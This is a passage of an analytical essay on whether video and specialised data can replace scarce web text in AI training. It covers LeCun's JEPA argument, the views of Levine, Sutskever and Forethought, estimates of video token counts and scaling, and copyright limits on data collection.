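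The difference in speed is much more robust, and LeCun is right that sight delivers raw data far faster than language does. On his 2025 figures, someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 19 bytes per second, so even the lowest visual rate in the table is more than 6,000 times faster. Reading the model's training text would take a person around 300,000 years at 12 hours a day. LeCun gives 450,000 years, which fits eight hours a day.

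Children born blind receive no visual data, yet they still learn that dropped things fall and that an object continues to exist when it is out of reach. This understanding may therefore not come from visual data. A sighted child also spends those 16,000 hours grabbing, pushing and falling over, so the comparison can't separate the effects of seeing and acting. LeCun himself credits "observation and interaction", and he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a simulated world might work in place of the physical one.

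### Bytes are not information

A more basic objection is that a byte of video usually contains much less information than a byte of text. In a film of a quiet room, each frame is almost a copy of the one before. Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames per second takes about 187 megabytes per second, but a streaming service can send a good version using well under one megabyte per second. Text compresses much less. A model with Chinchilla's loss could in principle compress text to about 2.8 bits per token, roughly a tenth of its usual size.

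LeCun compares uncompressed bytes for both the child and the model. The retina discards a lot of visual information before it reaches the optic nerve, so the compression rate for video files doesn't apply directly to his figure. But the child's lead is only 1.3 to 1, so a small difference in compressibility could reverse it. If the child's visual signal could shrink a hundredfold and the text only tenfold, the model would have received about eight times as much information as the child.

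Lex Fridman put a version of this objection to LeCun, who accepted that language might contain more information because it is already compressed, but replied that redundancy is an advantage. In self-supervised learning, a model predicts one part of its data from another without labels. This depends on the parts being related, and the more redundant the data, the more structure the model can find. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records the same reply in notes on one of LeCun's posts, saying that redundancy "is precisely what you need for Self-Supervised Learning to work well".

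The reply is correct but incomplete. Random noise has no redundancy, and a model can learn nothing by trying to predict it. But a film of a blank wall is almost perfectly redundant, and a model can predict it by copying the last frame. Redundancy is useful when it takes some understanding to exploit. For example, when a ball rolls behind a sofa and comes out at the other end, only a model that has kept track of the ball can predict its reappearance. A byte count doesn't show how much of a video's redundancy is of this useful kind. Once LeCun appeals to redundancy, comparing the child's total with the model's no longer settles much, and the argument depends on whether a training method can get a model to learn the harder predictions as well as the easy ones.

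### Predicting pixels or predicting a representation

The obvious way to learn from video is to predict frames as language models predict words. The model sees the start of a clip and predicts the next frame pixel by pixel, and training reduces the difference between its prediction and the real frame.

LeCun thinks this fails because a frame has too many possible continuations. A language model chooses from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so it can give each one a probability. A small colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible frames has more than 360,000 digits, far too many for any model to list. A model that has to give a single prediction does best by averaging the possibilities.

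Suppose a ball is about to bounce off a post, left or right with equal chance. A pixel on the left will be white (1) if the ball goes that way and black (0) if it doesn't. A model that predicts white has a squared error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 0.5. A model that predicts mid-grey has an error of 0.25 every time. Training therefore favours grey on both sides, and the predicted frame shows two faint balls, even though the real ball only goes one way.

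LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he and his colleagues at Meta had spent about ten years trying to predict video this way, and he called attempts to learn good visual features by reconstructing pixels "essentially a complete failure". He also objects that predicting pixels wastes effort on irrelevant detail. In a roadside video on a windy day, the model has to predict the movement of every leaf, which no driver needs to know.

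His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder, a network that turns a clip into a list of numbers, processes the visible part of the clip, x. Another encoder processes the full clip, y. A predictor then tries to get from one list to the other, and training reduces

‖Pred(Enc(x)) − Enc(y)‖²

The encoder's representations are lists of numbers. Because the model never has to redraw the frame, the encoder can keep a car's position and drop the exact position of each leaf. Developers can also give the predictor an action, such as a turn of the steering wheel, which makes it a world model that can help with planning.

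Without a safeguard, this method can collapse, which means the encoders give the same numbers for every clip. The error is then zero, but the model has learned nothing. One remedy is to push the representations of different clips apart. Another is to train only one encoder directly and make the other a slowly updated copy of it. In the 2025 slides, LeCun concedes that nobody completely understands why the slow copy works. Meta's video version, V-JEPA, also hides the same region in all 16 frames of a clip, so the model can't fill the gap by copying from the previous frame.

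Uncertainty that matters remains even when a model drops detail. A goalkeeper, for example, still needs to know which way the ball will go. LeCun's full design therefore includes a latent variable, an extra input whose different values stand for different outcomes.

The case against pixels has weakened. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step. Different noise produces different frames, so the ball can go left in one and right in another without a blur. Tong and colleagues used a related method, mostly on encoded frames. When they tried raw pixels, the model produced worse images but answered questions about pictures almost as accurately, and they call learning from pixels a promising direction. LeCun is an author of that paper, although he still maintained in his 2025 slides that generative architectures "DO NOT work" for images and video. His complaint about wasted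 effort is harder to dismiss, because a diffusion model still has to generate details such as the leaves.

### What would test each claim

To test the modest claim, a developer could train two models on the same text with the same computing power, then give one raw video and the other more passes through the text. If video can substitute for text, the model given video should do better in law, mathematics and programming, which don't depend on pictures. If it does better only on video, the new data has added a medium without replacing what text provided. Dean doesn't specify which result he expects. Tong and colleagues found that adding raw video left a model's ability to predict text almost unchanged, which suggests that video interferes little with learning from text but doesn't show a general gain.

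LeCun's stronger claim, that models *must* learn physics from something richer than text, needs a harder test. A video model that learns physics would show that video is enough, but text might be enough too. The test therefore also has to include text-only models and use questions whose answers nobody has written down, such as whether an oddly shaped object with given measurements will tip over. If LeCun is right, text-only models should stop improving on these questions however much text they are trained on, and training on video should help.

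The video in such a test should have no captions, because with captions nobody could tell whether a model had learned from the video or from the text. LeCun calls language "a crutch" for vision systems. Even video without captions may not rule out the influence of text, since the default encoder in the experiments by Tong and colleagues had learned from images paired with text.

Testing LeCun's preference for predicting representations requires a separate comparison between two models of the same size trained on the same clips, one to predict pixels and the other to predict representations. If the pixel model did just as well on tests of physical understanding, LeCun could still be right that models need video, but he would be wrong about how they should learn from it.

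## The case that broad gains must come from elsewhere

Those who doubt that specialised data and video will bring broad gains have different reasons, and someone could accept one and reject the others. Sergey Levine thinks video lacks something that text contains. Ilya Sutskever and Adam Hunt worry that models carry too little of what they learn from one kind of task to another. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues more hopefully that better learning methods will eventually reduce the need for data.

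### Text as a record of thinking

Levine, a robotics researcher at UC Berkeley and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose models for robots, told Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* that the idea of getting intelligence from video prediction is even older than the idea of getting it from text. Video has never been scarce either. Yet predicting it has mostly produced models that generate more video, rather than models that can answer questions and write programs, as text prediction has.

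Levine's explanation comes from a June 2025 essay, *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, two paragraphs of which latentnumber (2025) quotes in an online discussion. He suggests that language models gained some of the abilities of a mind through a shortcut. People had already worked out how to make sense of the world and recorded the results in writing, so a model can copy parts of human thinking without discovering how people learned to think. He calls this "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". Someone might instead infer from the success of such a simple training method that the mind learns in a similar way, much as physicists trust Hooke's law because such a simple equation predicts the behaviour of springs so well. If that were right, the same method should work on video too, and a model that watched enough of it should come to understand the physical world as people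 do.

Suppose a driver writes, "The coast road is longer, but it has no traffic lights, so I take it before nine." To predict the end of that sentence well, a model has to follow the driver's reasoning. Dashboard video shows the car turning towards the coast, but not the driver's reason for taking that road.

In the interview, Levine adds that video gives a model too many things to learn. Someone trying to predict everything outside a window could spend decades studying how crowds move, or how ice particles behave in clouds, without getting to the other. In text, writers have already picked out the things people care about. LeCun makes a similar complaint about the leaves in a roadside video, but he wants an encoder that drops unpredictable detail, while Levine wants the model to have a goal. A person who watched sport for a year before hearing that they had to play tennis would have wasted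 most of the year, whereas someone who knew from the start would have watched the right things. Levine hopes that robots, which always have a job to do, will be able to use video in the same way.

The weak point in Levine's argument is the comparison between video models and language models. Plenty of video exists, but developers may not have trained on it as heavily as on text, and Dean said in early 2025 that Google was using only a little. A fair comparison would need models of similar size and computing power. Video models have also improved. Google's Veo 3 can trace the edges of objects and solve simple mazes without specific training for either task, although it learned from captioned clips, so text may account for some of this ability.

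Even if Levine is right about video, his argument supports some kinds of specialised data. A lawyer's notes on a difficult case record a kind of human thinking that the public web rarely contains. If models gain ability by copying thought, DePue's plan to collect such records looks more promising.

### Finite data and poor generalisation

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist, and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In December 2024 he accepted an award for a paper he had co-written ten years earlier, according to Dastin (2024), in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*. In his talk he said that computing power keeps growing but data doesn't, because "we have but one internet". The Decoder reports that he compared training data to fossil fuel and spoke of "peak data". According to a transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*,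 he said that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end".

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever described an advantage of pretraining that RL lacks. Developers never had to think hard about what to include in pretraining, because they wanted all the text they could get, and more of it made a model better at almost everything. In RL, they have to choose the tasks, and Sutskever suspects that they often take inspiration from the public tests on which they want a new model to look good. If models also generalise badly, their scores will rise much faster than their usefulness. He gives the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second.

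He compares such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed with him that the second student would probably have the better career. On this view, buying specialised data is like giving the first student more practice. It adds real skill in the field but doesn't supply whatever made the second student good at everything else.

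Sutskever says models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and considers this fundamental. He accepts that evolution gave people a head start in sight and movement, which animals have needed for hundreds of millions of years, but not in mathematics and programming, which are too recent. Since people learn those quickly as well, he concludes that they have a better way of learning. His answer to LeCun's argument about how much children see is that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, even though a child of that age spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. If he is right, extra hours of video are a poor substitute for whatever the child already has.

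The evidence for this is fairly thin. The bug story is an anecdote about models from late 2025, and nobody has given a person and a model the same lessons from the same starting point. Sutskever thinks some principle of machine learning could close the gap, but he declined to describe it, so outsiders can't judge whether it would work. His company had raised $3 billion by then, and its appeal to investors depends partly on the claim that the usual recipe isn't enough.

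Levine has seen more encouraging signs. A language model can write a recipe in the phonetic alphabet that dictionaries use for pronunciation, though it has almost certainly never seen one. One of his company's laundry robots picked up two T-shirts by accident and put the spare back in the bin, which nobody had set out to teach it. He thinks models begin to recombine familiar skills like this once their training is varied enough. That would make specialised data more useful, because developers wouldn't need examples of every situation. But these are new combinations of skills the models already had, and Sutskever is more concerned with how much practice a model needs to learn something new.

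Patel pointed out that a developer who accepts the diagnosis can either add a wider variety of training tasks or find a method that lets a model learn from one task and improve at others. Ho went into business to supply the tasks, while Sutskever is looking for the method.

Hunt suspects, with about 40% confidence, that models are becoming more specialised over time. For him to be right, some abilities must stall or decline while programming and mathematics improve, whereas Sutskever could be right even if each new model were better than the last at everything. Testing Hunt's claim would require giving successive models the same tasks from fields that developers hadn't targeted. Writing is an obvious candidate, but readers disagree about what good writing is, so an apparent plateau might reflect that disagreement.

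### Whether better learning methods can make up for missing data

Forethought asks whether a shortage of data could prevent an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. It focuses on a software intelligence explosion, in which nearly all the progress comes from better methods and computing power hardly grows.

Forethought divides data shortages into three types. Developers may lack quantity (more data like what they have), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) or coverage (any data at all on some skill). An archive of finished financial models, for example, doesn't cover how an analyst builds one. Forethought then considers four ways in which data might hold AI back.

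| Bottleneck | Why it could stop progress | Forethought's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of every job | Today's methods would need millions of examples per job, which could take decades to collect | AI researchers will first invent a method that learns from as few examples as a person needs |
| Growth in training data | Past progress came with exponential growth in data, which can't continue | Better software means getting the same ability from less data and computing power |
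| Data better than human work | Developers now draw on human experts, who can't demonstrate superhuman skill | RL already produces some such data, and a model can produce more by thinking for longer |
| Writing about new techniques | Models understand current AI methods from millions of human-written pages, and a new invention has none | Models can write their own examples, at some cost |

Forethought expects the last two to slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. In its example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If lack of data makes each step take 50% longer, they last six months and a month and a half, so the second is still much faster. This assumes the delay is about equally severe at each step, though in this example the second step would have to take six times as long as planned before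 the acceleration disappeared. If the original steps were four months and three months, doubling the second would be enough.

The reply about jobs depends on the difference between a trained model and a learning method. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered each game. The Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, began as a design for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Forethought therefore thinks that a learning method AI systems develop on digital tasks would also work on real jobs.

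These examples show that a method can work in many fields, but not that it needs little data in each. AlphaZero had to play millions of new games to learn Go, and Transformers need large new datasets for images and sound. A very efficient method might still exist, and people are evidence that one is possible, but the argument assumes that it will be found. One reader, commenting on Forethought's newsletter, doubts that an explosion could start before AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Researchers need good judgement about which ideas to pursue, and in a fast-moving field they have to update it from very few examples. Forethought expects AI systems to match human researchers before they learn that efficiently, because they can compensate with speed, numbers and constant checking.

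Forethought takes data shortages before that point much more seriously, and largely agrees with DePue about the near term. It says limits on the quantity and quality of text are already reducing the gains from pretraining, and that skills learned through RL still seem to generalise poorly. If that continues, developers may have to create data for most parts of AI research, perhaps by recording researchers' screens.

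Forethought's scenario also depends on specialised data at the end, much of it video, though better methods reduce how much developers need. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. It guesses that AI would then automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

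### Three substitutes for more human text

RL on checkable tasks relies on computing power as pretraining relies on text. A model may take thousands of steps before a checker scores its answer, so each attempt takes a lot of computation and teaches the model relatively little. Sutskever expects developers to make better use of value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going before it ends, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. He thinks value functions would make RL more efficient but wouldn't let it do anything it couldn't eventually do without them.

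RL can also go beyond human examples, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 7,919 × 6,841 is 54,173,879, but finding those two factors from the product takes much longer. Similarly, an expert can set and grade a problem that she couldn't solve herself. Whether RL can replace the broad gains that came from text depends largely on whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work, which has to be measured.

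Synthetic text is text that a model writes for training. A model might turn a chapter on contract law into a hundred exam questions, or explain the same rule to readers with different backgrounds. This gives the next model more ways to learn what the chapter contains, but it can't supply a court decision that is missing from both the chapter and the first model's knowledge. A model can add something new by working through a problem. It might think about a proof for an hour, then check it and save it. Training on such proofs teaches the next model to find similar ones in minutes. Forethought cautions that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that includes some human text. It also notes that a model won't learn a new idea from a few papers, because it needs to see the idea used in many different settings.

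The remaining substitute is to learn more from the same data. Forethought estimates that language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. If a model trains on 30 trillion tokens, the person's total would be between 30 million and 300 million. This comparison leaves out everything the person has seen, as LeCun would object. But people can also learn algebra from a fairly short textbook, and it is hard to see how watching the world would supply most of what the book leaves out.

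Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, tested how well a developer could train a model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. With 200 million tokens, adding parameters and repeating passes over the data eventually led to overfitting. They got better results with about 30 times the usual weight decay, and better still when they averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the best combination could match their baseline with about a fifth of the data. A single, much smaller model trained to imitate the group kept most of the benefit.

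A fivefold saving in training data would be valuable if it held for the largest models. At the historical growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, it would cover a little under two years of growth in training data. But the usable stock of public text is about 1.5 million times larger than the set in this experiment, so it is far from certain that the saving would hold at that scale. Even if it did, it would close less than one of the five or six factors of ten between models and people in data efficiency. Kim and colleagues found that their techniques also got more out of a collection of mathematical text, which suggests that data efficiency could make small specialised datasets more useful rather than replace them.

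### Progress since "peak data"

Progress did not slow after 2024, as it should have if general text had been nearly used up and nothing could replace it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale, with GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-5 at 150. OpenAI's o1 scored about 142 in December 2024, the month of Sutskever's talk. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, a rise of 25 points in 21 months, or roughly 14 a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar rate of about 15 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025, almost twice the earlier rate.

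This counts against anyone who expected AI to stall, but Sutskever had predicted that developers would change their recipe, not that progress would end. Forethought says that the shortage of good web text held models back in 2025, and that RL and other new techniques kept up the overall pace. The index can't confirm this, though it may well be right, because over the same period developers also bought far more expert data, used more computing power, improved their training methods and let models think for longer before answering. They may have added a lot of video as well. DePue could credit the expert data and Forethought could credit RL, and both explanations would predict the same rise in the index.

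General text may not have run out yet, since the median forecast for when it will is 2028. If it hasn't, some of the index's rise since 2024 probably came from more web text, and the index doesn't yet show what happens without it. Laboratories don't publish what they train on, so outsiders can't check. Finding out would require training the same model several times, each time replacing one kind of data with an equal amount of another. Developers can do this privately on smaller models, and probably do.

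The index also can't show whether Hunt is right, because it gives each model a single number and many of the underlying tests cover mathematics, programming and science, the fields developers have worked on hardest. A model could gain 14 points a year from those fields while its writing stayed the same.

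## How much video and specialised data can be used

How much video is available to replace general text depends on what counts as a token of video. Common tokenizers split a page of text into roughly the same number of tokens, but an hour of video can come to 11,000 tokens if one counts the spoken words, or more than 100 million if one counts small patches of every frame. Specialised data is often easier to count but harder to get, because much of it belongs to people and organisations with good reasons to keep it private.

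### Estimates of the video stock

Villalobos and colleagues estimate the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens. They estimate that online video would add the equivalent of 1,350 trillion tokens and images 300 trillion, based on the amount of text that would hold about as much useful information. They give no uncertainty range for the video and image figures, which depend on how much text an image or video is assumed to be worth.

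Villalobos and colleagues began with still images. Earlier research suggested that an image carries at least as much information as three tokens of text. Image encoders often use hundreds of tokens per image, but many of those are probably redundant. They took the geometric mean of the two extremes, 3 and 300, which is about 30 tokens per image.

For video, they started with YouTube, where people upload more than 500 hours every minute, or about 0.95 trillion seconds a year. They treated each second as one image and assumed ten years of uploads at that rate. YouTube gets about 7 percent of internet traffic, so they assumed that it also holds about 7 percent of online video:

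0.95 trillion seconds × 10 years × 30 tokens ÷ 0.07 ≈ 4,000 trillion tokens

That is three times the published figure. A rate of 10 tokens per second gives 1,350 trillion almost exactly, so the calculation probably used 10 even though the explanation gives 30.

Epoch AI got a lower total by starting from an estimate of 14 billion YouTube videos with an average length of 615 seconds. These add up to 8.6 trillion seconds, which it rounded up to 10 trillion for the whole internet. It cited YouTube's 7 percent share of traffic as a reason to think that other sites don't add much, while Villalobos and colleagues used the same figure to multiply YouTube's total by 14. The two estimates nearly agree about YouTube but differ more than tenfold about the whole internet. The lower total seems more plausible because most traffic outside YouTube goes to sites that aren't mainly for video, though it may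 leave out a lot of video on social networks.

Epoch AI's central guess is that a second of video is equivalent to 22 text tokens, which makes 10 trillion seconds equivalent to 220 trillion tokens. But it considers anything from 2 to 290 tokens per second possible, so the total could be anywhere from 20 trillion to 2,900 trillion.

Recording more video would be easy. Manufacturers made about 7 billion camera sensors in 2020, and Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if all of them recorded for a year, they would produce over 1,000 times the existing stock of video. Much of this footage would be of little use for training because it would show only empty rooms or the insides of pockets.

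### One hour, counted in different ways

Someone who talks at 150 words a minute says 9,000 words in an hour, or about 11,000 tokens. The count could be as high as 15,000, since Google says 100 tokens equal 60 to 80 words for its models.

Counting pictures gives much larger token totals. Suppose a developer keeps one frame every five seconds and shrinks it to 336 by 336 pixels. Cutting each frame into square patches 14 pixels wide gives 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens, one per patch. An hour of video has 720 such frames, or about 415,000 visual tokens.

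Google's developer guide *Video understanding* says that Gemini models sample one frame per second by default. Fora Soft, a software company citing the October 2026 edition of the guide, gives 258 tokens per frame, or 66 at low resolution, plus 32 tokens per second for sound. At 258 tokens per frame, an hour of video comes to about 929,000 tokens, or just over a million with sound. The 258-token rate has changed little over time. Anand, in *How does Gemini process videos?*, quotes the same rate from an older edition, and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI* lists 258 tokens per second for live video. *Media resolution*, a copy of another Google guide, gives 70 tokens per frame for the low and medium settings.

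Models that generate video need far more detail. Google bills for 5,792 tokens per second of generated 720p video, according to eesel AI's *Gemini Omni Flash pricing*. A blog post, *Embodied AI == Unlimited Training Data*, counts every frame of a 33-second clip in full high definition and arrives at about a million tokens, even after software compresses each block of 16 by 16 pixels across 8 frames into one token.

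| What is counted | Tokens in one hour | Tokens in 10 trillion seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Speech at 150 words a minute | 11,000 | 31 trillion |
| Text equivalent, Epoch AI's central guess | 79,000 | 220 trillion |
| One frame per second, Gemini's low setting (66 tokens) | 238,000 | 660 trillion |
| One frame every five seconds, 576 tokens each | 415,000 | 1,150 trillion |
| One frame per second, Gemini's higher setting | 929,000 | 2,580 trillion |
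| 720p video as Google bills for generating it | 21 million | 58,000 trillion |
| Every frame in full high definition, compressed in blocks | 109 million | 304,000 trillion |

Of these counts, only Epoch AI's text equivalent is meant to measure how much useful information the pictures contain. The visual token counts measure how much a model has to process, and a developer can raise them tenfold by choosing a finer grid for the same video.

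The smaller counts also leave out movement. A glass that falls from a table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. At one frame per second, the sampled frames may show the glass on the table and then the pieces on the floor, but not the fall. Anand quotes Google's warning that this rate can miss the details of fast action. Tong and colleagues also sampled their training video at one frame per second. Anyone who values video for its physics, as LeCun does, will therefore probably need one of the larger counts, while a small one can be enough for narrated lectures.

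### How much of it is worth training on

In an online exchange about data supply, one participant called visual data nearly unbounded. Another pointed to a rough calculation that assumed only 1 percent of video is useful. He thought 1 percent was much too low, but said that even assuming 100 percent wouldn't much change the conclusion that video is limited too.

One percent of the estimated 1,350 trillion tokens of video is 13.5 trillion, slightly less than the text that Meta used for Llama 3. If training sets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, adding that 1% to 300 trillion tokens of text would delay a shortage by less than three weeks. Using all the video would delay it by about two years, or a little over three if video can also be repeated four times with as much benefit as text. Delays of two or three years are long enough to matter to a developer.

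The useful share also depends on the purpose. A ten-hour film of a log fire is useful for almost nothing. A video about making bread might be useful for what the baker says or for how the dough stretches, or it might add nothing because the training set already contains many similar videos.

In Google's newer processing mode, the model reads the transcript and then loads only the parts of the video it needs, instead of taking in every sampled frame. Google says this uses up to 88 percent fewer tokens on long videos and improves quality by about 7 percent. Most of the frames evidently weren't needed to answer questions about the videos, but they could still be useful in training, when the questions aren't yet known.

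### Turning speech into text

The soundtrack is the easiest part of a video to use. Speech recognition turns it into ordinary text, which a developer can add to pretraining without changing the model. If somebody talked throughout all 10 trillion seconds of online video, the transcripts would contain about 31 trillion tokens. The real total must be lower, because many videos contain only music or game sounds. Podcasts add little. Epoch AI cites an index of 143 million episodes, totalling about 350 billion seconds, which would yield roughly a trillion tokens.

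Developers have used video this way for years. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to help train GPT-4. At 11,000 tokens an hour, that is about 11 billion tokens, or less than 0.1 percent of GPT-4's dataset, which outsiders have estimated at 13 trillion tokens. If the report is right, OpenAI had used only a tiny part of what YouTube could supply.

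Other developers used existing captions. In July 2024, journalists reported that the Pile, a widely used open training set, included captions from about 170,000 YouTube videos. Willison (2024) points out in *33 items tagged “youtube”* that the Pile did not include the videos themselves.

Transcripts may be more valuable than their size suggests, because people explain things aloud that they wouldn't bother to write down. But much of what people say in a video depends on the picture. For example, "Put this bit behind that one" is nearly worthless in the transcript of a bicycle repair video, because the reader can't see which parts are meant.

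### Why larger models need relatively more visual data

A stock of visual tokens several times larger than the stock of text wouldn't go as far as it sounds if models need more visual tokens to learn from. Tong and colleagues measured this for models trained on text and pictures together. They took several fixed amounts of computing power and, for each amount, trained models of different sizes to find the best balance between parameters and tokens. As computing power C grows, the best number of parameters N and the best number of tokens D grow like this:

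| | Parameters N | Tokens D |
|---|---|---|
| Language, dense model | C^0.47 | C^0.53 |
| Vision, dense model | C^0.37 | C^0.63 |
| Language, mixture of experts | C^0.41 | C^0.59 |
| Vision, mixture of experts | C^0.36 | C^0.64 |

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, apart from any reserved for text or pictures. The best number of parameters (N) and the best number of training tokens (D) each grow as a power of the computing power available. The two exponents add up to 1 because training takes computing power roughly proportional to N × D. For language in a dense model, the exponents are almost equal, as Hoffmann and colleagues found for text alone. For vision, it is better to use a smaller model and more data.

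A combined model has only one size, however, so what matters is how much data each medium needs at the same N. For vision, N grows as C^0.37, which means that C grows as N^(1/0.37). Substituting this into D gives

vision: D grows as N^(0.63/0.37) = N^1.70

language: D grows as N^(0.53/0.47) = N^1.13

The ratio of visual tokens to text tokens therefore grows as N^0.57, where N is the number of parameters. Compared with its value for a model with one billion parameters, the ratio is about 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters (100^0.57) and about 51 times as high at a trillion (1,000^0.57).

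Suppose, for illustration, that a model with a billion parameters needs 20 billion text tokens and 20 billion visual tokens. At 100 billion parameters, it would need about 3.6 trillion text tokens and 51 trillion visual tokens. At a trillion parameters, it would need 48 trillion text tokens and roughly 2,500 trillion visual tokens. The last figure is close to the number of tokens in all the video on the internet, using Epoch AI's count of seconds and Gemini's higher rate of tokens per frame.

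The factor of 51 is only a rough estimate. Because the exponents are rounded to two decimal places, the factor could be anywhere from 35 to 80 on that account alone. Tong and colleagues measured the error for vision on still images, not video, and their main comparisons went up to about 10^21 arithmetic operations. Training a trillion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter takes over 100,000 times as many. Still, a gap between the two exponents matters over such a range, even if the true factor is 20 rather than 51.

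A mixture-of-experts model narrows the gap. It divides parts of the network into many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. One of Tong and colleagues' models used only 1.5 billion of its 13.5 billion parameters for any one token. Language benefits from having many parameters, and experts add them with little extra computation, so more of the computing budget can go to training on text. With this design's exponents, the ratio of visual to text tokens grows as N^0.34, where N counts only the parameters in use. Relative demand for visual data rises about 5 times at 100 billion parameters and 10 times at a trillion.

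The narrower gap between language and vision is less helpful than it sounds for a developer who is short of text, because it comes from language needing more tokens at a given model size, while the exponent for vision hardly changes. A mixture of experts makes the two media easier to train together, but it may use up the stock of text sooner. Epoch AI makes the same point about mixture-of-experts models in general.

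### What an hour of video costs to process

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For a dense model with 100 billion parameters, an hour of speech as text takes about 7 × 10^15 operations, while an hour of pictures at Gemini's higher rate takes about 6 × 10^17, or more than 80 times as many. One pass through all 10 trillion seconds of video would process 172 times as many tokens as there were in Llama 3's training text. A developer would do that only if the model learned more from video than from other uses of the same computing power, such as reinforcement learning or more passes over good text.

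Processing video with an already trained model is much cheaper. Google charges $0.30 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so an hour of video with sound costs about 31 cents. A developer could process a million hours for around $310,000, plus the cost of the model's output, and keep only the clips that look useful.

Preparing video for training also takes work. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes a robotics company that trained on more than a million hours of video. It had to increase its processing speed from 14,000 hours a week to 440,000. At the old speed, a million hours would have taken well over a year. Lorica argues that human video needs a lot of conversion and checking before it can be used to train a robot.

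### Permission to use video

Some developers have collected video without waiting for permission. In August 2024, the news site 404 Media reported on leaked messages from Nvidia about collecting video for a model called Cosmos. According to the summary of the report in Willison (2024), *5th August 2024*, Nvidia took most of the video from YouTube, using download software and rotating internet addresses. The headline gave the rate as "a human lifetime" of video per day. If a lifetime is 80 years, that is about 700,000 hours a day, almost as much as people upload to YouTube in a day. At that rate, downloading isn't the main obstacle for a large company.

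YouTube's terms don't allow downloads of this kind without permission, and many creators object to the practice. Abigail Thorn, whose video captions were included in the Pile, called the use of her work theft in a post that Willison quotes. Google is in a much better position than its rivals because it owns YouTube, so how much video is usable depends partly on who wants to use it. China has a similar divide. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that the messaging app WeChat and the video app Douyin don't share their data with outside developers.

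American courts have so far only partly supported developers' use of copyrighted work for training. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, and that Anthropic could buy printed books and scan them. But he didn't extend this to the pirated copies that Anthropic had kept in a permanent library, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Days after Alsup's ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the evidence before him but wrote that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because the models' output could flood the market for the originals.

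Neither case was about video. If other courts follow Alsup in looking at how a developer got its copies, bulk downloads that break a platform's terms will be harder to defend than purchased discs or licensed archives. The question was still open in August 2026, when the technology analyst Ben Thompson proposed a law that would make collecting training data fair use (Willison, 2026).

Licences may settle some of this without the courts, but they are becoming more specific about which uses they allow. Lorica describes an academic publisher that lets AI products look up passages in selected books but explicitly forbids training on them. He also describes a trial system in which a website can respond to an automated visitor with a price for access. Such arrangements suit a company that wants to look up a few pages, but they are a slow way to assemble a billion hours of video from millions of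 owners.

### How much specialised text exists

The public part of specialised data is fairly small. A generous estimate of ten million research papers a year, each 10,000 tokens long, gives 3 trillion tokens over 30 years. That is 1 percent of the usable stock of general text, and much of it is already on the web. Many fields have far less data, so its value has to come from its content rather than its volume.

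Private text is a much larger stock. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people receive about 100 trillion emails a year. If a tenth are unique and average 50 words, they contain about 625 trillion tokens. Nobody knows how many of those are about work, but even a small fraction would exceed the research literature. They also estimate that Meta's messaging apps produce 165 trillion tokens a year. That figure looks too low, because they count an average message of 5.66 words as 4.5 tokens when it should be about 7, which would bring the total close to 260 trillion. Most of it is probably chat, and its quality for training is unknown.

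Some scientific data is even larger in bytes. Villalobos and colleagues note that astronomy and genomics produce several million terabytes a year, which they convert to a stock of around a million trillion tokens. But the data is noisy and extremely repetitive. Epoch AI points out that at most 0.4 percent of the human genome differs from person to person, and estimates that removing duplicates would shrink biological sequence data to tens of trillions of tokens.

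### Getting access to it

Owners can't simply sell much of this data, because it is confidential. A law firm's files contain its clients' secrets, so the firm can't license them without the clients' consent. A bank's records describe its customers, and an engineering company's drawings may belong partly to its suppliers. Training adds a further risk of disclosure, since models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word. An owner who would let a model look up one document under supervision may therefore refuse to let a developer train a model on the whole archive.

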